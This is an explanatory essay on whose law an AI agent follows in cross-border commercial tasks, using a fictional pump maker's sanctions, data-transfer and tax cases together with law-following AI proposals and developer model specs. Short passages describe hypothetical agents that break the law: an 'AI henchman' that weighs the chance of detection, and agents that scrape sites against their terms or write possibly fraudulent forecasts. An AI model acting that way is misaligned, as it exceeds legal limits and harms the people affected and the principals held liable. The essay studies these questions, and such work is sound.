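# Whose law an AI agent follows in cross-border economic tasks

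## Why one task can fall under several countries' laws

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting through software, for instance by placing orders, sending payments or moving data. A company that operates in several countries can give an agent work that crosses borders, and the countries involved may regulate that work quite differently. The deployer (the firm that puts the agent to work) or the developer (the company that trains the model the agent runs on) may tell the agent to refuse anything illegal, but that instruction gives little guidance until someone decides whose law counts.

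Two bodies of law are relevant to cross-border tasks. Conflict of laws, or private international law, determines which court hears a cross-border case, which country's law the court applies, and whether the judgment has force abroad. The international law of jurisdiction governs how far a state may apply its own statutes beyond its borders. Both developed around people and companies, long before software could make purchases.

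### One firm, three tasks

Tarnwick, a fictional pump maker, has an American parent company with two subsidiaries. The Dutch subsidiary makes and sells the pumps, and the Singaporean one handles the group's finances. All three companies use the same AI agent, which runs on servers in Ireland and is built on a model from a US developer.

In Task A, the agent sells a batch of pumps from the Dutch subsidiary to a buyer in Cuba. It quotes a price, agrees a contract, sends the invoice and books the freight.

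In Task B, the agent moves the Dutch subsidiary's customer records to Singapore, where the sister company will score each customer's credit. Many customers are farmers and plumbers trading under their own names, so the records contain personal data.

Task C concerns the fees that other manufacturers pay to use Tarnwick's patents. A manager tells the agent to book this licence income wherever taxes are lowest and rules are lightest.

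In Task A, Tarnwick's Dutch subsidiary is subject to conflicting US and EU laws. The US Cuban Assets Control Regulations prohibit dealings in Cuban property by any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines that phrase to include any company that US citizens, residents or companies own or control, "wherever organized or doing business". This covers the subsidiary because its parent is American. But the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) forbids companies incorporated in the EU to comply with certain US laws, and its annex lists the Cuba regulations. The subsidiary therefore breaks US law if it sells, and EU law if it declines because US law requires it to. A US licence or an EU authorisation would resolve the conflict,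 but an agent told only to "refuse illegal tasks" has no instruction that covers the case.

### Court, law and judgment

Just Peace The Hague's *Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH)*, a profile of the treaty organisation that works on these rules, lists the main uncertainties in cross-border dealings: which authority has jurisdiction, which law applies, and how other countries recognise and enforce the decision. Suppose Tarnwick's pumps reach Cuba and fail within a month, and the buyer wants its money back.

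The buyer first needs a court, and the contract may name one, since commercial parties can usually agree on a forum in advance. If it doesn't, the buyer will probably have to sue in the Netherlands. *International jurisdiction law*, a handbook chapter by Ryngaert, describes the defendant's residence or domicile as the basic rule for jurisdiction in civil-law countries. For suits over activity abroad, American courts similarly require the defendant to be "essentially at home" in the United States.

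A Dutch judge who takes the case may have to apply another country's law. Under the European Union's *Rome I Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), the judge applies the law the parties chose for their contract, even if it is the law of a country outside the EU. If they chose none, a sale of goods normally falls under the law of the seller's country. So a court in Rotterdam could have to decide under Singapore law whether a pump in Havana was defective.

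A judgment has force in the country that produced it, but a winner who needs to collect in another country depends on that country's courts to recognise it. In 1992 the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) began work on a single treaty to cover both the jurisdiction of courts and the recognition of judgments. By its own account, it later narrowed the project to international cases in which the parties had agreed on a court, and that became a 2005 convention. A convention on judgments followed in 2019, and countries may recognise more judgments than it requires. The grounds for refusal that HCCH lists include public policy, lack of due process and conflict with another judgment.

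Task A offers a clearer example of a judgment that one country issues and another won't enforce. The EU regulation on foreign laws also bars recognition of any court judgment or administrative decision from outside the EU that gives effect to the listed US statutes. A US penalty against the Dutch subsidiary for the Cuban sale could therefore be valid in the US but impossible to collect in the Netherlands.

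### Where the parties may choose the law

Most of the pump dispute falls under private law, which covers contracts, injuries and other claims between private parties. In these matters, the parties can often choose the governing law. They might do so because they know English sales law, for example, or because neither side trusts the other's courts.

In public law, by contrast, people usually have no say in which state's rules bind them. Public law covers crime, sanctions, tax and most of data protection, where the state itself sets and enforces the duty. Rome I reflects this divide by excluding "revenue, customs or administrative matters" from its scope. If Tarnwick and its Cuban customer choose Singapore law in their contract, that law will govern the warranty and the damages, but the US ban on the sale will still apply. Even in private law, the parties cannot avoid every rule by choosing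 another country's law. A court may have to apply a mandatory rule, which a country regards as so crucial to its public interests that it applies whatever law the parties chose.

In a contract case, a judge looks for the law that governs the issue and usually settles on one. In public law, each state's authorities ask only whether their own statute covers the act. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, from the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that no choice-of-law rules apply to US federal statutes, so how far they reach abroad is purely a matter of interpretation. US courts do presume that federal statutes cover only conduct at home unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, and in some fields, such as bankruptcy, they also limit the reach of US law out of respect for foreign states. But these are limits a country places on its own law, and they do not determine which of several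 countries' laws applies. A task like Tarnwick's can therefore come under one contract law and four or five public laws at once.

### What entitles a state to regulate

Customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, allows a state to regulate only what it has a genuine connection to. Ryngaert sorts the accepted connections into five principles, while the Transnational Litigation Blog lists six because it treats effects as a separate ground. The connections that matter for a firm like Tarnwick are territory, nationality, effects and the protection of the state's own interests.

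Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. The Netherlands may regulate what happens to records in a Dutch office, and Singapore may regulate what its local company does with them after they arrive. A state can claim jurisdiction over an offence that begins or ends on its territory, so a single transfer between two countries gives both a territorial claim.

US courts have applied US law on the basis of very slight links to US territory. Ryngaert cites a 2013 foreign-bribery case in which the court relied on emails that had passed through a US server. He also cites the 2016 prosecution of Reza Zarrab under US sanctions law. There the court reasoned that anyone who routes a payment through an American correspondent bank, which handles payments for a foreign bank that has no US branch, is exporting a service from the United States. Ryngaert finds such links problematic because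 people cannot foresee which countries an email or a payment will pass through, but he adds that other states have hardly protested.

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a matter to a country's law, and an AI agent can create one without anybody noticing. If Tarnwick's agent invoices the Cuban buyer in dollars instead of euros, the payment may clear through New York, which would give the United States a territorial claim in addition to the claim it already has through the parent. The Irish servers might give Ireland a similar but weaker claim.

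States also regulate their own nationals abroad, including companies, which usually have the nationality of the country where they are incorporated. The US ban on bribing foreign officials, for example, covers US citizens and residents wherever they are, as well as businesses organised under US law or run mainly from the United States. The Cuba regulations also treat a foreign company as American if Americans control it. The European Community protested against this theory in 1982, but the United States has not withdrawn it. Tarnwick's Dutch subsidiary is the kind of company it was meant to cover.

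Tax jurisdiction is narrower. Most states tax people who live or earn income in their territory, but do not tax non-residents on the basis of citizenship; the United States is the well-known exception. Task C depends on these two connections, residence and source, because a group can rearrange both on paper. Ryngaert also identifies a rarer ground relevant to Task C, anti-evasion, which lets a state apply its law to artificial arrangements set up abroad to get around it. EU financial rules describe such an arrangement as one that "intrinsically lacks business rationale". Anti-evasion does not cover genuine business between foreigners with no other link to the regulating state.

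Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The standard example is competition law. When exporters in one country fix prices, their own government may not act, since the profits go to domestic firms, while the importing country's regulators want to intervene because its consumers pay more. Such disputes between the United States and Europe were common in the later twentieth century. Ryngaert treats the doctrine as an expanded form of territorial jurisdiction and is wary of using it in criminal law, where an effect alone may be too weak a connection. In Task B, a computer in Singapore produces the credit scores that leave a plumber in Utrecht unable to buy on credit. Dutch authorities could claim jurisdiction based on that effect as well as on the origin of the data.

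Protection of the state's own interests began as a ground for punishing foreigners who committed espionage or counterfeited currency abroad. Ryngaert writes that most observers would now extend it to administrative rules that a state adopts for national security. This clearly risks overreach, because states largely define their own security. Trade law provides some outside check. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel required members to spell out the security interests they invoke.

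A current example is OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 2(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14404* (2026), from the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. It cites a threat to national security and took effect on 5 November. It exposes foreign persons to sanctions if they operate in Cuba's electronics, manufacturing, marine or technology sectors, whether or not they have an American owner. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that people in those sectors risk sanctions but are not sanctioned automatically. If the US parent sold the Dutch subsidiary to Dutch investors, the control theory would no longer cover the pump sale, but the subsidiary could still be put on a sanctions list, depending on what the buyer does with the pumps.

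Two further grounds, the nationality of a victim and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy and torture, have little to do with pumps.

This scheme does not rank one country's claim above another's. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential American legal treatise of 1987, held that international law required states to weigh their interest in regulating against that of other states. Its successor dropped the idea because state practice did not support it, as the Transnational Litigation Blog notes. Overlapping laws are therefore normal in cross-border business. The overlap is often harmless, since a firm can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. Task A is harder because the EU regulation makes it an offence to obey the US rule.

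A state may legislate for conduct abroad, but in principle it may not send its officials there to arrest people or seize goods without the other state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and the limit mostly holds, although states now argue about orders that compel internet companies to hand over data from foreign servers. The United States cannot stop a crate of pumps on the quay at Rotterdam, but it can act against assets and people within its own borders, and Tarnwick's parent has plenty of both there. A firm's exposure to enforcement therefore depends on where it keeps its money and staff. A law can still apply where the state cannot enforce it, so an agent would be wrong to infer that an action is legal because the state cannot reach the firm.

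### Who owes the duties

None of these laws binds Tarnwick's agent itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems, unlike corporations, are not currently legal persons, so they cannot hold legal rights and duties. Some scholars propose giving agents duties of their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder hands the work to a team of agents. One scrapes websites, perhaps against their terms of service; another borrows from patents; a third writes glowing forecasts that may amount to fraud. Kolt calls such agents "de facto" subjects of law because in practice they either comply with the law or break it. But a court would have to look for a human or a company to hold responsible, and Kolt expects it to be difficult to hold the founder responsible for acts that the agents took on their own.

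In Tarnwick's case, the first laws to check are those that apply to the deployer. The Dutch subsidiary is the seller in Task A and holds the customer records in Task B. It owes the duties that come with those roles whether a clerk or software does the work. The parent also has its own duties as a US company.

Employees also have their own legal duties, which can differ from the firm's. If the sales manager in Rotterdam who set up Task A is a US citizen, the manager is personally subject to both the Cuba regulations and the EU regulation. The Cuba regulations cover US citizens "wherever located". The EU regulation covers EU citizens who live in the EU, other residents except while they are in their home country, and anyone else who acts in a professional capacity on EU territory. A Dutch colleague who could give the agent the same instruction is subject to the EU regulation but is not herself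 a US person.

The developer is further from the sale. As a US company it must also obey the Cuba regulations, but it is much less clear than in the seller's case whether supplying a general-purpose model to a Dutch pump maker amounts to a dealing in Cuban property. Developers do have some duties concerning what their models do. Kolt and colleagues point to recent California and New York statutes on the most advanced models, which refer to the risk that a model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Those statutes regulate the company that builds the model and do not make the model itself a defendant.

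Kolt and colleagues also list the places whose law an AI system might follow: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions are. For Tarnwick, these include the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, Ireland and Cuba. The list is a fair starting point, but an agent has no nationality under present law, which the list can obscure. When Tarnwick's agent asks whether the Cuban sale is illegal, it has to specify whether it means illegal for the Dutch subsidiary, the American parent, the developer, or the manager in Rotterdam who typed the instruction.

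## What it means to require an AI agent to act lawfully

Legal scholars have proposed building AI agents that refuse illegal orders, and OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct their models to do so. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, makes the fullest case for such agents. It proposes that an agent be loyal to its principal, the person or firm it works for, but only within the law. The agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

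### Loyalty within the law

O'Keefe and co-authors contrast this design with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal on balance. A henchman still obeys most laws most of the time, because fines and lawsuits hurt its principal. Their example is a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Given Task A, a henchman would estimate the chance that the US Treasury notices a shipment of pumps to Cuba, whereas a law-following agent would have to work out whether the sale is legal.

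The model for this requirement is the law that governs human agents, such as brokers and employees. In American agency law, an agent must generally obey the principal's lawful instructions, but need not carry out an order that could expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative penalties. Courts will not enforce a contract in which an agent promises to do something unlawful, and an agent who breaks the law on instructions remains personally liable. O'Keefe and co-authors use agency law as a baseline, but don't want to apply all of it to software. Agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has an independent duty to obey the law, and an AI agent without that duty would carry out orders that a human employee could refuse.

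The comparison is imperfect because a human agent refuses partly out of fear of punishment, and nobody can jail an AI agent. The article therefore proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, as "legal actors" that need not have rights. It also proposes requiring the people who build or run these agents to design them to comply, at least where the stakes are high. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants worried that talk of "legal actors" would draw attention away from developers, while others thought that duties would be unworkable without some rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal.

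O'Keefe and co-authors argue for basing an agent's constraints on law rather than on its developer's own ethics. They cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, leading many people to conclude that the company had built its employees' politics into the product. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group. The law of a republic has, in the article's words, "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values", since elected legislatures make it and independent courts check it. Law also has practical advantages, because people broadly agree on where to find it, it is usually clearer than moral principles, and there are procedures for settling disputes about what it means.

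The proposal focuses on core criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, with less emphasis on niche fields, and it would let an agent run some legal risk. It presents the case as strongest for agents that exercise government power, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and leaves open when binding requirements are justified elsewhere. Some workshop participants thought ordinary liability could give private firms enough incentive to behave. Sanctions, data transfers and tax planning by a pump maker are therefore at the edge of the proposal's scope.

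### The missing question of jurisdiction

The article ends with a list of questions for further research. One is which laws an agent should have to follow. In discussing it, the article ranks laws by importance, since it matters more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking, but does not consider which country's laws count. The omission is understandable because the article is mostly about American government, whose agents have an obvious legal system to obey. Another question on the list does concern other countries, namely how to keep autocracies from using law-following agents for repression.

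The gap affects how an agent would reason about any single law. O'Keefe and co-authors consider having the agent predict what a court would decide, and compare this to how American federal judges sometimes have to predict a ruling by a state's highest court. Those judges already know which state's court to predict, whereas Tarnwick's agent would first have to settle which country's. If it predicts an American court in Task A, the sale is illegal without a licence. If it predicts a Dutch court, the sale is legal, and declining it because of the US ban is an offence.

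The argument from legitimacy is also weaker across borders. A US statute has much of its authority over Americans because they elect Congress. Tarnwick's Dutch staff do not elect Congress, and the EU has expressly rejected the application of the Cuba regulations to them. No court can settle the question for both sides, although a procedure for settling disputes is supposed to be one of law's advantages over ethics. "Follow the law" is therefore an incomplete instruction, though this is hardly a reason to go back to the developer's own values.

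Kolt and colleagues treat jurisdiction as a design decision. They list the places whose law might apply, from the location of the servers to that of the people affected, and ask who may choose among them: legislators, courts, developers or users. A user who is free to choose can pick any country whose law allows the task. A developer who makes the choice is deciding, for example, how far US sanctions law governs a Dutch company, which governments have disagreed about for decades.

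They start from established conflict-of-laws principles and suggest that an agent could identify the applicable law from real-time location data, information about the user or deployer, or an agreement that names a jurisdiction. It could then look up the rules in a regularly updated legal database or take them from its standing instructions. None of these methods would be enough for Task A. Location data would place the agent in Rotterdam or on a server in Ireland but would not reveal the subsidiary's American owner, and an agreement would not displace the US ban.

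Kolt and colleagues also suggest that an agent could follow the rules that would apply if it were human. That works well for fraud, which is illegal nearly everywhere. In Task A, the result depends on whether the designers have in mind the American manager in Rotterdam or the Dutch colleague.

An agent that instead tried to obey every country claiming authority over its task would fail in Task A, and it would aggravate a problem raised at the workshop. Legislators often write rules expecting patchy enforcement, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues mention research on replacing selective enforcement of the EU's data protection law with automated monitoring, which could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. The effect could be larger across borders, because an agent that obeyed every claim would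 follow even laws that states cannot enforce abroad.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its instructions for its models in the Model Spec, and has reworded the rule on law several times. In the first version, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". A later wording, quoted in *Law-Following AI*, kept only the ban on engaging in illegal activity. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is looser again, saying that the model should "operate within applicable legal constraints", which can vary with circumstances such as where the developer and the user are. OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notices in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* deal largely with teenage users and do not mention the rule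 on law.

OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on its models, which here is Tarnwick. If the Dutch subsidiary holds the account and the manager is in Rotterdam, both locations mentioned in the rule are in the Netherlands. The rule gives these locations only as examples of relevant context, so it also allows the model to consider a US law that applies because of ownership, but it gives the model no reason to look for one.

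OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and the law rule also ranks lower than it once did. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it among the "platform" rules, then the top level. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed that level "root" and raised it above the "system" level. The October text puts the law rule at the system level, where OpenAI can override it but users and customers cannot.

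Most of the rule's detail concerns local versions of a model. If a country's law requires changes to the model's answers, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. Local law also doesn't override OpenAI's red lines, which include a ban on facilitating persecution or mass surveillance. These provisions cover what a model may tell people in a particular country, but they don't address cases like a shipment that is legal in one country and illegal in the other.

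Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Under an early version, again quoted in *Law-Following AI*, the model had to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgement. It lists the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh, alongside others such as privacy and personal autonomy. It notes that legality varies by jurisdiction but has no rule for choosing between jurisdictions. In Task A, an agent running on Claude would have to weigh both the US ban and the EU regulation without instructions on which should prevail.

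### Breaking the law, helping to break it and enforcing it

An instruction to act lawfully may impose up to three duties: not to break the law, not to help others break it, and to make others obey it. If Tarnwick's agent sends the invoice to Havana, it performs part of the sale. If it only drafts the invoice for the manager to send, it is helping with the sale. This difference may matter little to a court, because the legal duties fall on people and companies either way and helping with an offence is often an offence too. But it matters to a developer, who must decide how far a model should take account of what users do next.

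In its rule on legal constraints, OpenAI accepts that the model has a duty not to break the law. A separate root rule, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", covers helping others break it. The ranking of the two rules is slightly odd, because OpenAI can override the model's own duty to comply but nobody can override the ban on helping others.

The ban on assistance depends on what the user reveals. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but refuses if the person intends to build one. When intent is unclear, the model should normally assume the best and comply, and it should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A manager who orders pumps for Havana has revealed nothing illicit. But an agent could reasonably ask whether Tarnwick has a US licence, because that is a question of fact rather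 than intent, and OpenAI's rules for agents favour checking with the user before costly or irreversible steps.

The Model Spec does not tie "illicit" to any country's law. When two of its root rules conflict, it defaults to inaction. Extending that default to conflicting laws would be a mistake in Task A, where inaction can itself be the offence.

Another of OpenAI's root rules bars the model from taking on extra goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. However, OpenAI itself monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to law enforcement.

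Anthropic's constitution reaches a similar position with fewer fixed rules. Under it, Claude should weigh both the harm it causes directly and the harm others cause with its help, but treat direct harm as generally worse. The constitution puts many limits on Claude intervening against harms it hasn't been asked to address. For now it essentially rules out unauthorised whistleblowing, on the ground that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough.

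*Law-Following AI* is mainly about the agent's own conduct. It leaves open whether US law could forbid an agent from advising on lawbreaking, since the First Amendment might protect such advice. It also considers a mild form of enforcement, in which government agents refuse to deal with other agents unless those are verifiably law-following. Across borders, a certificate that an agent is law-following would have to specify a legal system. Tarnwick's agent and its Cuban buyer's agent could each hold a valid certificate for a different system and disagree about whether the sale is lawful.

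### Legality and legitimacy

Under a legality standard, an agent refuses all illegal tasks and no others. Under a legitimacy standard, it also considers whether someone is gaining or using power fairly, openly and subject to checks. None of these proposals and documents adopts the legality standard alone. O'Keefe and co-authors do not want law to be the only constraint, and Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment, their term for designing AI around legal rules and methods, as a "lower bound". OpenAI forbids some work that is lawful in many places, such as producing political messages designed to manipulate a particular demographic group.

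Still, the legality standard is appealing for economic requests. Ordinary business often hurts people lawfully. A price cut can ruin a competitor, and a new machine can put people out of work. People disagree about which of these harms are wrong, but legislatures have drawn lines that firms can plan around. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI classes it as a violation if the model raises ethical questions instead. If developers refused to help with every lawful trade they disapproved of, a few companies would in effect regulate commerce in countries where nobody elected them.

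The main objection is that the law may permit a harmful concentration of power, and an agent that refuses only illegal tasks would then help bring it about. Laws can fail to anticipate what AI makes possible, and people who already have power can change them. O'Keefe and co-authors argue that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to cooperate, and that obedient software would remove this safeguard. They propose an agent that refuses unlawful orders, but a leader who controls the legislature may be able to legalise those orders first. They also recognise that law-following agents could concentrate power in the courts, if a single judge's reading of a statute changed every agent's behaviour at once.

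Anthropic's constitution starts from the same dependence on human cooperation but does not make refusal depend on the law. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to take part, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution gives three questions for judging legitimacy:

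- **Process:** are people gaining or using power by methods widely recognised as fair, or through fraud, coercion or the circumvention of legal limits?
- **Accountability:** do meaningful checks, such as courts and elections, still apply to that power?
- **Transparency:** is the action open, or does it rely on concealment?

These questions are useful across borders because an agent can often answer them before it knows which country's law applies. If Tarnwick's manager told the agent to hide the Cuban buyer's name from a bank, the lack of transparency would be a warning sign under any legal system. The questions are much less useful for ordinary trade. An open, honestly documented sale of pumps to Havana gives nobody alarming power and passes all three, but it is still illegal under US law without a licence. In Task C, the agent has to consult the law to answer the process question, because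 whether Tarnwick circumvents a legal limit by booking its licence income in a low-tax country depends on the tax rules of the countries involved.

OpenAI also has aims that go beyond legality. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future of AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", and the Model Spec commits OpenAI to not letting models erode participation in civic processes. Such aims raise the problem that made law an attractive standard. The developer writes the test of legitimacy, its model applies it, and a firm that disagrees with the result cannot appeal to a court.

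Workshop participants discussed fiduciary duties as another way to cover harms that the law permits. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, owes a duty of loyalty to the people whose interests they look after. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a proposal to give AI systems such duties towards a wide group, possibly including the general public, and to have the systems balance those duties against one another. Such an agent might object to a lawful task that a law-following agent would carry out. In Tarnwick's case, the agent's designers would have to decide whether "the public" includes people in Cuba, the Netherlands, the United States or all three.

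## How the applicable law is found, and how well AI models find it

Courts use a fairly standard method to decide whose law governs a cross-border case in private law. A judge first classifies the issue, for instance as a matter of contract or of injury. Each class has a connecting factor, such as the seller's base or the place of damage, that determines which country's law the judge applies. Finally, the judge checks whether a mandatory rule overrides the result.

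In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) list the choice of applicable law first among the difficulties for an AI judge. They warn against confusing it with the choice of which court hears the case.

Suppose Tarnwick's Dutch subsidiary lets its agent answer price enquiries. A contractor in Lyon asks about forty pumps, and the agent quotes €3,800 each, although the list price is €4,800. The contractor accepts and relies on the figure in its own bid to a water company. Tarnwick then refuses to deliver at that price. The contractor sues in Rotterdam for breach of contract and misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that it acted on to its detriment.

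### The contract claim

Under Rome I, the parties' choice of law comes first. They can make it expressly, or it can be clear from the contract and the circumstances, and the country they choose needs no link to the deal. A standard form may contain such a choice that nobody thought much about. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, the Dutch Supreme Court treated a "Paramount clause" as a choice of law in November 2025. This clause is a common line in shipping documents about the rules for carriage by sea. An agent that books freight on a carrier's standard terms could therefore agree to a choice of law.

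If the parties to a contract choose a foreign law but everything else about the contract is in one country, they are still bound by the rules of that country that contracts cannot exclude. Consumers also keep the protection of their home country's law if the seller directs its business there.

The Lyon contract doesn't specify a governing law, so the default rule selects the law of the seller's country. A company's country is where it has its central administration or, if a branch made the contract, where the branch is located. A judge can depart from the default if the contract is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, but there is little reason to do so when a Dutch manufacturer is selling Dutch pumps, so Dutch law governs.

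An agent that correctly concluded "Dutch law" would still start with the wrong text if it went straight to the Dutch civil code. The Netherlands and France have both joined the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), which applies automatically to a sale between businesses in two member countries unless they exclude it. The judge will therefore mostly use the convention to decide whether there was a contract and what the buyer can claim for its breach. Dutch domestic law fills the gaps, such as whether a mistake makes a contract invalid.

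Under the convention, Tarnwick's real intention counts only if the contractor knew it or could not have been unaware of it. A quote of €38 would have been an obvious mistake, but €3,800 looks like a good price, so Tarnwick will probably have to honour the quote or pay damages.

Rome I is unlikely to help Tarnwick argue that it never consented because software sent the quote. It lets a party use its own country's law to show a lack of consent, but only where it would be unreasonable to judge the party's conduct by the law that governs the contract. Kern overstates this provision in *From Code to Consent*, writing that a party may always use its own country's law to show that it made no binding contract. Tarnwick's own law already governs here, and a firm that set up an agent to send quotes would struggle to show that the result is unreasonable.

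### The misrepresentation claim

Rome II, a companion regulation of 2007, covers claims outside contract. Its general rule applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the cause arose or where indirect consequences follow. If both sides live or are based in the same country, that country's law applies instead, and a judge can again depart from the rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. Unfair competition, product liability and intellectual property have their own rules. Rome II excludes violations of privacy, so a claim by one of Tarnwick's customers over the records in Task B would depend partly on national conflict rules.

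Rome II also has a provision on safety and conduct rules. Suppose Tarnwick's agent remotely raises the pressure on a pump in Lyon and floods a neighbour's cellar. French law governs the neighbour's claim because the damage is in France. But when the court assesses Tarnwick's conduct, it must take account, as a matter of fact and so far as appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where the event that caused the damage took place. If that event was the agent's command, the court has to decide whether it took place in Rotterdam, where Tarnwick runs the agent, or in Ireland, where the server is.

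Rome II has a separate rule for liability that arises from dealings before a contract, and it covers the contractor's misrepresentation claim. The rule applies the law that governs the contract, or would have governed it if the parties had concluded one, so both claims fall under Dutch law. An English lawyer would call the misrepresentation claim a tort. A model that relied on that label could easily apply the general tort rule by mistake, which would probably lead to French law because the contractor lost its money in France.

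### The American approach

American states have no Rome I or Rome II, and each has its own conflict rules. Roughly half use the second *Restatement of Conflict of Laws*, published in 1971 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. For injuries, courts in these states apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the events and the people involved (quoted in Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism*, 2026). They weigh where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties are based and where their relationship is centred. Other states, including Wyoming, keep an older, simpler rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened.

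Under the *Restatement*, a court deciding a misrepresentation claim considers where the claimant received the statement and relied on it, where the defendant made it, and where each of them is based. If the contractor could somehow sue in an American court that used this test, most of those places would be in France, and the court might well choose French law, whereas the Dutch court chose Dutch law. The American court would also have to decide where an AI agent "makes" a statement, which the 1971 *Restatement* does not address.

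The Institute has been drafting a third edition since the mid-2010s and has approved it in instalments. The drafts replace much of the open-ended weighing with firmer rules. A court would first ask which states' laws cover the facts and then, if those laws conflict, which has priority. Each state's courts decide whether to follow a new edition or keep the old one, so the Institute's approval does not change the law by itself.

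### Mandatory rules

Once the Dutch judge has decided that Dutch law applies, she still has to check for mandatory rules. Under Rome I, a court always applies its own country's mandatory rules. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful. No such rule prevents the delivery of forty pumps to Lyon. If the pumps were going to Havana, sanctions could matter at this step.

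This step matters most to an agent told to refuse illegal work. An agent that stopped after identifying the law of the contract would know what Tarnwick owes the contractor if a delivery fails, but not whether Tarnwick was allowed to make the delivery.

### Which facts can tie an agent to a country

The places on Kolt and colleagues' list, from where an agent's servers are to where the people it affects are, carry very different weight in private law. Some are also cheaper for a firm to change than others, and a firm that can change the connecting factor, the fact that determines which law applies, can choose its law.

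The server is the easiest to move. A cloud provider could shift Tarnwick's agent from Ireland to Finland overnight without anyone in Rotterdam noticing. Contract law largely disregards the server's location for that reason. Under the 2006 UN convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a place does not become a firm's place of business merely because the firm's equipment is there. Kern reports that twenty countries have ratified the convention. Public law is less consistent, as shown by the American bribery case built on emails that passed through a US server.

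Svantesson's *AI and Private International Law* illustrates the difficulty of locating AI training with an Italian company that develops an AI tool. The model and its training data are on servers in the United States and Singapore, and the staff are in India and Nigeria. Svantesson thinks the training has no single location, though a lawyer might imagine that it does. The same is true of an agent in use, which may read a file in one country, call a model in another and send an order to a third.

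Although a developer cannot easily move its headquarters, its customers can easily switch to a developer based elsewhere. Tarnwick could replace its American model with a Chinese or French one in an afternoon, or run an open model on its own machines. Where the developer is based also has little to do with most of the agent's work. A sale of pumps from Rotterdam to Lyon does not come under American law just because an American company trained the model that wrote the invoice. The developer's location matters more when somebody sues the developer itself.

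The location of the person giving instructions is nearly as easy to change as the server's. A manager can open a laptop in Dubai or pass the task to a colleague in Singapore. Svantesson asks whether it should matter that an employee worked on a system for a couple of hours during a stopover in Singapore, and it is hard to see why it should. Under Rome I, the applicable law does not depend on where a company's employee happens to be, though it can depend on where a consumer lives. Few people would move to another country just to change the law that governs a purchase.

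The deployer's seat matters most in contract. Setting up a company abroad can take a few days, but under Rome I the seat is the place of central administration, so a registered address in another country is not enough for a seller that still makes its decisions in Rotterdam. A corporate group can more cheaply sell through a subsidiary it already has abroad. If Tarnwick's subsidiary in Singapore signed the Lyon contract as seller, the default rule would select Singapore law, but the subsidiary would really have to be the seller, with the tax and liability that follow. A choice-of-law clause costs even less. Conflict of Laws reports that in 2025 Nigeria's Court of Appeal upheld a contract in which two Nigerian companies had agreed on South African law and South African courts.

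The place of harm is the hardest factor for a deployer to change, at least when the harm is physical. The flooded cellar is in Lyon, and Tarnwick can't change that by moving its servers, staff or even its seat.

Financial harm is harder to locate. Svantesson describes a 2021 trademark dispute in which an Australian court reasoned that an Australian company suffers its economic loss in Australia, which comes close to making the victim's address decisive. The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Universal Music* (2016), a case about jurisdiction. Lawyers in Prague had made a drafting error that multiplied by five the price a Dutch record company was to pay for shares in a Czech label. The court held that payment from a Dutch bank account was not enough on its own to locate the damage in the Netherlands.

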